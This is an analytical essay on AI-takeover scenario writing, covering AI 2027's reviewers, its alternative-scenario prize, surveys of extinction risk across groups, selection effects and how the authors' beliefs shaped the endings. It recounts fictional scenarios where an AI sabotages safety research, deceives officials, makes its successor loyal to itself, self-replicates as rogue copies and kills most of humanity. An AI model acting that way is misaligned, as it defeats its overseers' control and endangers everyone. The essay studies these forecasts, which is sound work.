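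*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making, presents $336 million in Open Philanthropy grants for alignment research as a sign that stories about superintelligence influence where resources go. The figure is weak evidence about scenarios in particular, because it covers research on AI systems, not storytelling. But it helps explain where scenario writers come from, because grants like these create jobs in which people think full-time about AI takeover. Altman and Amodei, however, did not need grants, and Aschenbrenner had investors.

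### Who reads the drafts

Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before it came out. The AI Futures Project thanks 79 of them by name but doesn't give their employers. Sorting them by their publicly known main job around April 2025 gives these approximate counts:

| Main affiliation | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| AI safety, AI governance and forecasting groups, and their funders | 31 |
| Policy institutes and government | 8 |
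| Technology founders, writers and similar | 8 |
| Universities | 6 |
| AI companies | 5 |
| Former AI company staff working independently | 4 |
| Unclear | 17 |

Half of the 62 people whose affiliation is reasonably clear come from AI safety or related fields. Another coder would classify a few people differently, and the 17 unclear cases could shift the proportions. Most of the current and former company staff on the list have worked on safety or governance, as have two of the academics, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann. Classifying people by what they work on, rather than by affiliation, would therefore raise the AI safety group to about 40 people, or two thirds.

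The list may also understate the role of AI companies. It includes only people who agreed to be named, and an OpenAI employee had more reason to decline than a blogger.

At least five of the 79 have written scenarios themselves: Hammond, Juijn of the Centre for Future Generations, Chessen, Greenblatt (later, for *AI 2040*) and Alvin Ånestrand, who wrote an alternative to *AI 2027*. Scenario writers are the obvious people to ask because they know where scenarios usually fail, but they also tend to share the same assumptions about which details matter.

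The reviewers included skeptics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, has argued for years that today's methods won't lead to AGI. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found the scenario "scarily plausible" but much faster than he expected, and made a token donation to the project. The team estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without help from AI, and about a year with it. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who also reviewed the scenario, argued in print after its release that this would require every part of the research to speed up, because a single slow step would delay everything else.

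The *AI 2027* team answered by endorsing a reply from Greenblatt, another reviewer. He argued that once AIs were better than the best human researchers at everything, no human task would slow the research down, so the serious objection is a shortage of computing power for experiments. Newman's criticism seems stronger for the early stages, when AI can automate only some of the work. He was objecting to a central premise of the story, and a reviewer who does that will usually have to write something else, because a premise is harder to get changed than a date or a chip count.

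Think-tank authors could compare drafts in the AI Scenarios Network, which Convergence Analysis founded in July 2024 and which grew to more than 30 researchers from different organizations. The Centre for Future Generations describes it as an informal study group whose members met regularly to share ideas and criticize one another's scenarios. The Centre's team also gave an independent group of experts a more formal role.

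That expert group was useful because even a systematic method depends on judgment. The Centre's team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. The answers can be combined in 512 ways, and the team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which a defense analyst might have kept. The team acknowledged that people differ about what is plausible and hoped the experts would notice what it had missed.

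Sharing drafts is another reason not to treat the Brussels and Berkeley scenarios as independent of each other. It probably improved each scenario but also made the whole set more similar.

### Where a scenario appears

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, helped build a custom website for *AI 2027*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone in 2025. Scott Alexander introduced both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* on his widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten, and the team also shared *AI 2040* with Axios before publication. Within weeks of the release of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had appeared on a *New York Times* podcast and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and his and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had 166,000 views.

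Publication is the step with the largest gap between permission and access. An unknown author can post on LessWrong or a personal blog without anyone's approval, but nobody arranges interviews for them, and reaching a large audience depends on people who already have one.

### The $2,500 invitation

The AI Futures Project tried to get other people to write by offering $2,500 for an alternative scenario. It also offered $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast. The three authors whose work it named as models were Clymer and Laine, who came from AI safety research, and Hammond, one of the project's own reviewers.

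Three days after *AI 2027* was released, Yitz (2025) published the first notable response, *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, which accepted most of its technical assumptions but changed the politics. In this scenario, a trade war causes a depression. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, wreck their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. With chips scarce, superhuman AI does not arrive before 2030. Yitz considered this path semi-plausible but not the most likely, and admitted that "optimistic" was partly a joke.

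The team replied on its blog that any one shock is unlikely, but some shock is likely. As an illustration, it assigned a 30 percent chance each to a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 66 percent, while the chance of all three is about 3 percent. It is therefore fair to criticize *AI 2027* for leaving out such shocks and Yitz for including so many.

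About a month after the post, Kokotajlo commented that very few people had taken up the offer. He called Yitz's story the frontrunner in overall quality, but said it didn't meet the prize's standard, mainly because it ended too soon. He asked Yitz to continue through 2028 and 2029, give a best guess of when AGI would arrive, and describe how things would end for humanity. That's reasonable for someone who wants complete stories, but it makes the prize harder to win for anyone who thinks AGI is 40 years away, who would have to write four decades of history or give an arrival date they don't believe.

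Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, when somebody releases an AI that can copy itself across rented computers. By November about 100,000 rogue copies are running, most of them trying to make money. The constant trouble pushes the great powers to cooperate, and the story ends with two politically balanced "half-worlds" expanding into the solar system, overseen by superintelligent AI bound by treaty. Ånestrand added forecasts to support the story and invited criticism, but could not afford to offer prizes.

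Other responses turned into partial scenarios. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), by Max Harms, began as a section-by-section commentary but came to describe an alternative future with weaker security, more rogue AI agents and less concern for safety. David Abecassis, whom the team thanks for early feedback, wrote another branch of the story. In 2026 Lifland told AXRP that some people had submitted alternative scenarios, but they "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". He had wanted more work that built on *AI 2027*, especially given how much attention it received.

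One interpretation is that anyone could have written an alternative scenario, but few people chose to. The offer was public, and *AI 2027* drew about a million visitors, far more people than work in AI safety. Many readers took up a separate offer to bet against the team's forecasts, so skeptics were paying attention. They could have written alternative scenarios if they had good ones in mind.

The other explanation is that the invitation mainly reached people already in the circle. The known responses fit this well. Yitz and Ånestrand posted on LessWrong, Ånestrand was a reviewer, and Harms works at MIRI. Private submissions might look different, but Lifland's disappointment suggests that none was an outstanding entry from an outsider. However, the project had a million visitors and an appearance on Glenn Beck's show, so it is hard to argue that only insiders heard of it.

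The size of the prize explains more than either reading does. A serious scenario takes months to write, whereas placing a bet takes an evening. An entrant who needed only one month and had a one-in-four chance of winning would have an expected payment of $625. People who already worked on AI risk could enter using what they knew, sometimes on an employer's time. An outsider would have had to learn the subject unpaid, then satisfy judges whose examples of good work came from people who mostly shared their view of what was at stake. Although anyone could enter, doing so was worthwhile mainly for people who were already close to writing a scenario.

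A commission paid in advance would test this better than a prize. A larger prize aimed at different people would also help, and the Center for AI Safety's *Express interest for our upcoming fiction competition* describes plans for one. The competition would be free to enter, would welcome aspiring writers everywhere, and might pay up to $25,000 in total for stories about plausible near-term futures with advanced AI.

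## What AI safety researchers believe about risk, compared with other groups

AI safety researchers expect worse outcomes from AI than nearly any other group of experts, and they also have the strongest motive and the most paid time to write scenarios. It is harder to say how much worse, because surveys of these groups covered different events and deadlines and were sometimes conducted years apart.

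### The safety community's own numbers

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead efforts to prevent human extinction and other permanent disasters. In February 2026 its organizers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. The mean is so far above the median because nine people answered 70 percent or more.

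The attendees had different events in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. A 25 percent answer could therefore cover extinction, AI takeover with survivors and, for some respondents, rule by a small group.

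The organizers also asked for the year by which AGI would be 50 percent likely. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone had used it that way. Answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means timelines account for about 6 percent of the variation in those estimates. With 59 people, even this weak correlation could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. The correlation might be stronger in a more varied group, because nobody at the summit expected AGI later than 2045.

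Critics of the survey soon objected to how the organizers had chosen whom to invite. One complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by central members of that cluster, polled them, and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. This critic guessed that the cluster represents about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety. Another critic listed five other clusters, including MIRI, academic machine learning and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about half of those five were decently represented.

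The organizer who answered accepted that an event about existential risk selects people who worry about it, but thought the critic had exaggerated the effect of the memos. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos got attention, and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any. This is a good defense against the charge that the memos coached respondents, but it doesn't address the selective invitations, which seem to be the more serious problem for estimating what AI safety researchers in general believe. That problem matters less for studying scenario authors, many of whom come from the same few organizations and social circles as the guests.

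Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the group leaned slightly toward putting less effort into misaligned AI. The question was about where additional effort should go, so the answers don't show that respondents considered a human coup more likely. But they do suggest that the community worries more about rule by a small group than its reputation implies.

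### Machine-learning researchers

The nearest equivalent for the wider field is older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo once worked, ran the survey in the fall of 2023. It ran another round in 2024 but was still preparing the results in October 2025, so the 2023 figures remain the newest it has published.

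Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question. The simplest asked how likely AI progress was to lead to extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which adapted this version for its own survey. The summit's median is five times as high, even though its question had a cutoff of 2100 and this one had no deadline, which should have pushed the researchers' answers up. Some of the difference may come from how much AI improved in the two years between the surveys.

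AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that a higher response rate among worried researchers, which people often suspect, explains the median. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15 percent took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and these people are unlikely to have taken part out of a passion for AI safety.

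Other critics object to the question itself. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that the survey emphasized human extinction without specifying how it would happen, which distracted from more urgent problems. Grace's defense is that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that. Both points seem right. The survey shows that concern is common, but a respondent who wrote "5 percent" may have had no mechanism in mind, whereas a scenario author has to supply one.

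A less leading question gives a different impression. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" It concluded that existential threats were not most researchers' biggest worry. According to AI Impacts, only 4 percent of the people contacted responded. The two surveys don't really conflict, since someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can sensibly worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

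Researchers' opinions may also have changed since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a view about policy that someone could hold with a p(doom) of 5 percent or 50 percent, but it would be surprising if so many researchers wanted to slow down their own field while considering the risk negligible.

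### Economists, superforecasters and other panelists

The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, surveys repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers), 58 superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public. The institute's headline medians pool economists with the other experts, so they don't show economists' p(doom).

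In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers were 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The same report gives 12.3 percent by 2100 as the median forecast of four leading AI models on a similar question.

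Expecting slower progress could explain only part of why these experts are less worried than people at the summit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts under different assumptions about progress. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2 percent if AI was still merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if by then AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Even the higher figure is below the summit's 25 percent. Part of the remaining gap comes from how the event is defined, since an AI takeover that left nearly everyone alive would count at the summit but not in the institute's forecasts.

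The choice of event can affect estimates far more than this. In late 2025, *Prioritizing risks from AI* asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent, more than thirty times the panel's figure for 2030. But the survey counted either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so a bad enough software failure would qualify.

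The panel's timelines are also longer than the summit's. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The 17-year gap with the summit is probably an underestimate, because only the summit's date accounts for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

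Asking panelists to predict their colleagues' agreement can also cause confusion. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, noticed that the institute had reported answers to another such question as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. The institute promised a correction.

### The public

Ordinary Americans sound more frightened of AI than the experts do. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. A year later, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent called the pace of AI development "too fast",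 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". Roughly eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped.

The order reverses when the Forecasting Research Institute asks for probabilities. Members of the public on its panel gave a median of 35 percent to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. The public's estimate is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will probably destroy humanity. The surveys differed in respondents, deadlines and wording, but the most likely explanation is that people who answer "somewhat likely" in a short poll are expressing unease rather than a probability they would use elsewhere.

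The panel's experts seem to expect both more accidents and more benefits from AI than the public does, while many members of the public dislike where AI is heading. Only 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters.

### Two early attempts to close the gap

Before the panel existed, researchers tried to get the groups to persuade one another. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded good arguments as well as good predictions. In a summary of its AI forecasts, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that after months of argument, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, nearly eight times the superforecasters'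 0.38 percent.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed this with a smaller, more intense project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate their disagreement. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts found through staff at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

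The organizers counted only extinction or a near-total and practically permanent collapse, so most takeovers with survivors would not qualify. This narrow definition wasn't the source of the disagreement, because the groups also disagreed about the chance that more than 60 percent of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group put it at 32 percent and the skeptics at 1 percent.

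| Group | When asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Concerned participants | Spring 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Machine-learning researchers | Fall 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
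| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Skeptical participants | Spring 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |

These two projects are now useful mainly as history, because forecasters have since checked some of the tournament's predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Language models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

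This weakens the argument that everyone should defer to superforecasters about AI because of their record. It gives less support to the experts' extinction estimates, since a person can predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

Superforecasters have since changed their views of the technology. On the 2026 panel, they expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do, and they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts did. Superforecasters and experts are no longer divided over the speed of progress as they were in 2022, though this isn't quite a reversal, because the panel's experts are a broader group than the tournament's.

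### Why experts disagree

Rosenberg and colleagues ruled out some obvious explanations for the disagreement. The participants worked hard, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. They also agreed on much about the technology, and both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90 percent. They didn't expect the next few years to settle much. Answering one of the best short-term questions they found, whether independent testers would by 2030 detect dangerous abilities such as avoiding shutdown, would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average.

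The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the skeptics 30 percent, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, large falls in population and widespread misery. The skeptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from what has happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents.

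The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Scenarios are long chains of steps, so this trust may be a reason why people who find AI takeover plausible are also the ones who enjoy writing about it. It may not reflect a general difference in temperament, though. Skeptics can point out that no AI has ever taken over, while anyone who predicts a takeover needs a theory to explain why the future will be different.

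Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that knowledge of AI safety is another factor. The respondents fell roughly into two camps, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Many knew little about basic AI safety ideas. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts.

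AI safety researchers coined the term "instrumental convergence" and mostly use it among themselves, so whether someone knows it partly depends on how much time they spend with those researchers. People who worry about AI have more reason to spend that time. Skeptics' unfamiliarity with the term therefore doesn't show that they would worry more if they read more.

### How selection can produce pessimistic authors

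Self-selection could make scenario authors much more worried than their field even if studying AI changed nobody's mind. In an invented field of 1,000 researchers, 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent and 900 put it at 3 percent. The mean is (100 × 50 + 900 × 3) / 1,000, or 7.7 percent. If 5 percent of the worried researchers write a scenario but only 0.5 percent of the others do, there will be on average 5 worried authors and 4.5 unworried ones. The authors' mean will then be (5 × 50 + 4.5 × 3) / 9.5, or about 28 percent. The median will be 50 percent among the authors, compared with 3 percent in the field.

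Nobody in this example has misreported a belief, and nobody has kept the unworried from writing. Even among the worried, 95 percent wrote nothing. The result depends on how much more likely they are to write than everyone else:

| Worried researchers' chance of writing, relative to the others' | Authors' mean risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 7.7% |
| 2 times | 11.5% |
| 5 times | 19.8% |
| 10 times | 27.7% |
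| 20 times | 35.4% |

A factor of ten can build up in stages without any single employer or funder being very biased. If worried researchers are three times as likely as unworried ones to take a job that pays them to think about AI futures, and three times as likely to write a scenario once they have such a job, the combined factor is nine.

The same reasoning applies to the real surveys. Suppose a researcher's chance of joining the safety community is proportional to their risk estimate, so someone at 20 percent is four times as likely to join as someone at 5 percent. The mean among those who join is then the field's mean plus the variance divided by the mean. If the field's mean is the 16.2 percent reported in 2023, a standard deviation of about 17 points would raise the mean among those who join to the summit's 34 percent. The researchers' answers probably varied by at least that much,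 since half were at or below 5 percent and the mean was still 16. Selection could therefore account for the whole gap, although the surveys' questions weren't identical and the calculation can't show that selection caused it.

Willingness to speculate also affects who writes AI scenarios. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, argues that academics learned to avoid speculation after the "AI winters", when overpromising had damaged the field's reputation. In its account, they came to prefer rigorous results to predictions and remain somewhat more cautious than others when discussing the future. A professor with a p(doom) of 40 percent might therefore be less likely to publish a scenario set in 2029 than a nonprofit researcher with a p(doom) of 20 percent.

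The authors could still be closer to the truth than the field. If the true risk in the invented example were 50 percent, their mean of 28 percent would be much more accurate than the field's 7.7 percent. But their agreement would be weak evidence, because they would agree to some extent whatever the true risk was.

### Whether closer study raises concern

The rival explanation is that people who study AI risk carefully become more worried because the arguments are good. On this view, the summit's attendees know more about AI risk than other researchers do, roughly as cardiologists know more about hearts than other doctors do, and it would be odd to correct for that expertise as if it were a bias.

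In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

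This would be expected if the arguments persuade people once and the experts had already heard them. But then the experts should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and there was no significant relationship between familiarity and initial estimates. Self-selection may have hidden one, because newcomers who spend an evening at a talk about everyone dying are probably more worried than newcomers who stay home, which would bring their initial estimates closer to the experts'. The results also call for caution because Soares gave the talk and helped write both the book and the study, and because a survey taken minutes after a talk can't show whether opinions last.

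The adversarial collaboration is a tougher test, and its result favors selection. Eighty hours of reading and discussion barely changed the median skeptic's view. However, Rosenberg and colleagues had recruited people who strongly disagreed with the concerned group, and testing the most resistant people will understate how much study changes everyone else's views. AI Impacts also found that people who had thought little about the topic gave the same 5 percent median as the whole sample. This is weaker evidence against study than it seems, because only about 10 percent of respondents had a particular interest in the subject, and even if their answers were very different, they might not change the overall median.

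Researchers could get better data by asking students for risk estimates before they choose a specialty, then asking the same people again five years later. If selection explains the gap, those who enter AI safety will be more worried than their classmates at the start, and the difference won't grow much. If studying AI safety explains it, the two groups will start out close and diverge. Suppose, to invent some figures again, that the future safety researchers start at 20 percent and their classmates at 5, and that five years later they are at 25 and 5. Selection would then account for 15 points of the final 20-point gap.

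Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that the arguments were responsible, because people who join a field also get new friends, employers and reading lists. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both sides would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers are well informed, but it can also make a whole community's views drift together. To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the people around them, an experimenter could pay randomly chosen machine-learning researchers to study the best arguments from both sides for a few weeks, some alone and some inside a safety organization. A year later, the experimenter could compare their views with those of colleagues who did neither.

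AI safety fellowships could do a cheaper version now by asking every applicant for a risk estimate and contacting them all again after a few years, including the ones they rejected. Applicants who just missed a place should have started with beliefs similar to those of applicants who just got one, so a later difference between the two groups would measure the fellowship's effect on those beliefs.

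## How the authors' beliefs became two endings in AI 2027

Most stories have one ending, so an author who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent needs a rule for deciding whether the story ends in catastrophe. There are at least three such rules, and people who follow different ones can write opposite endings from the same belief.

### Three rules for choosing an ending

One rule for choosing an ending is to write the most likely outcome. If the only possibilities are a catastrophe and a good future, an author who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent will always write a good ending, as will one who puts it at 5 percent.

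Another rule is to choose endings at random, in proportion to their probability. An author who gives a bad outcome a 40 percent chance would then write a bad ending about four times in ten.

Authors can also write the outcome with the highest stakes. Suppose an author thinks showing readers a catastrophe is 50 times as important as showing them a good future. If the author multiplies importance by probability, they will choose the catastrophe if its probability is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. An author who cares most about the diseases AI could cure might use the same rule and choose a happy ending.

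| Author's risk estimate | Bad endings if the author writes the most likely outcome | Bad endings if the author samples | Bad endings if the author goes by stakes (50 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | 1 in 100 | Never |
| 5% | Never | 1 in 20 | Always |
| 40% | Never | 4 in 10 | Always |
| 60% | Always | 6 in 10 | Always |

Ten authors who each put the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent could write ten happy endings, ten bad ones, or a mix with about four bad ones. A reader who finds ten catastrophes can't tell whether the writers expect one or mainly want to prevent one.

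An author who wants to write the most likely outcome can apply that rule to the ending or to each step on the way there, and the two methods can lead to different endings. Suppose the author thinks a committee has a 60 percent chance of deciding to race ahead with a dangerous AI system. Racing leads to an AI takeover 60 percent of the time, and slowing down leads to one 10 percent of the time. The overall risk of a takeover is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40 percent, so the most likely ending is no takeover. But an author who picks the most likely event at each step will have the committee race and the AI take over.

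Lifland told AXRP that always choosing the most likely next event gives a "degenerate" story in which too little happens. Such a story leaves out every shock, even though the *AI 2027* team told Yitz that some shock is likely. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks they probably didn't go far enough. Adding a particular wild event gives critics an easy target, because any one such event is very unlikely.

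### Why the story takes place in 2027

The story's dates come from Kokotajlo's beliefs when the writing started and, according to Lifland, roughly match his median at that time. Kokotajlo thought that AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks, where they have to keep track of their progress and correct their own mistakes, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough to fix that. On every benchmark he found, AI would also reach the maximum score by 2027 or not long after if the trend continued.

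By the time the team published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". Lifland said that moving the story by a year or two, or making AI improve half as fast after it automated coding, would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team could adjust the figures for computing power fairly easily. It finished the forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed later, and these mostly explained the reasoning behind the existing story, although the takeoff forecast affected the spacing of some milestones.

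Lifland never expected AGI as early as 2027. A year before publication, his median was in the mid-2030s. It moved up to about 2031 after METR published data on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, but was back at 2035 by the time of the interview. Alexander also expected slower progress than the story shows, and suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four fifths of the possibilities were slower.

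Writing the story by repeatedly asking what comes next may also have made it faster. In the review that MIRI published, Max Harms compares this method to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take because their plan leaves out surprises. A war over Taiwan or a strict new law could delay AI by years, whereas few surprises could speed it up by as much. A story without surprises will therefore usually be too fast, and Harms predicted that people would later judge AI 2027 to be so.

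The choice of year can also affect the ending. Harms recalls hearing Kokotajlo say on a podcast that he would be much less worried if superintelligence arrived after 2030 than before. Suppose an author sees a 50 percent chance that it arrives by 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60 percent if it does and 20 percent if it comes later. The author's overall risk estimate is 40 percent, but in a story where superintelligence arrives in 2027, the most likely ending is a catastrophe. The author could choose that year for reasons unrelated to risk and still write a worse ending than the overall estimate suggests.

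Another early assumption in AI 2027 is that one American AI company, the fictional OpenBrain, is well ahead of its rivals. When Lifland and Kokotajlo started in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to have such a lead. By publication the race looked closer, but they kept OpenBrain's lead because changing it would have affected every chapter. Lifland now thinks that several companies will probably stay close together. He thinks this would make it at least somewhat less likely that a few people end up with all the power, and that it could produce a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs. Both endings might have been different if the team had started a year later.

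### The race ending

The team drafted the story one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had drafted *What 2026 looks like*, but this time they continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. In the foreword to the print edition of *AI 2027*, they say they did this many times, until they had a scenario they considered plausible.

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human and has goals of its own. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.

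In the ending the team wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. The new AI gives such good advice that officials come to rely on it for nearly everything, and by the end of 2027 humans have lost any real chance of regaining control. The AI still needs people to keep its power plants and factories running, so it waits until robots can do that. In 2030, it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

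Lifland said that on the most important questions, including whether AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought was most likely. This applies the first of the three rules one step at a time. They had numerical forecasts for computing power, the automation of coding and the speed of progress after that, but no similar forecast for whether a company's attempts at alignment would succeed, so on misalignment they had little to go on besides their own opinions.

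When asked how the team decided that the AIs would be misaligned, Lifland said this was probably "the median view of our team going in", and that such views are hard to change. He described himself as confused about how likely alignment is to go well. The assumption of misalignment did the most to determine the ending, but it was one of the least researched. The nearest thing to a forecast was a list of goals that an AI might develop. The team worked out on a whiteboard how an AI could go from flattering its users to actively deceiving them, and picked one set of final goals for it, which Lifland remembers them considering perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely.

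The authors say on the *AI 2027* website that they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending". A reviewer for Inference Magazine thought the story read more like a "backwards rationalisation" for a singularity, a burst of runaway technological change. There is no evidence that the authors worked backward. A team that expects misaligned AI and repeatedly asks what would happen next will probably reach a takeover without aiming for one.

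Redrafting may also have strengthened the effect of the team's beliefs. After the first draft, they knew how the previous version had ended, and they kept redrafting until the whole story seemed plausible. Their opinion of the ending could therefore affect which draft they kept as well as what they wrote. A team can favor one result this way even if it sincerely has no target. As an invented example, suppose 60 percent of drafts end in a takeover, and the team keeps two thirds of these but only one third of the drafts that end well. Then 75 percent of the stories it finishes will end in a takeover. Nobody has published a count of the discarded drafts or their endings.

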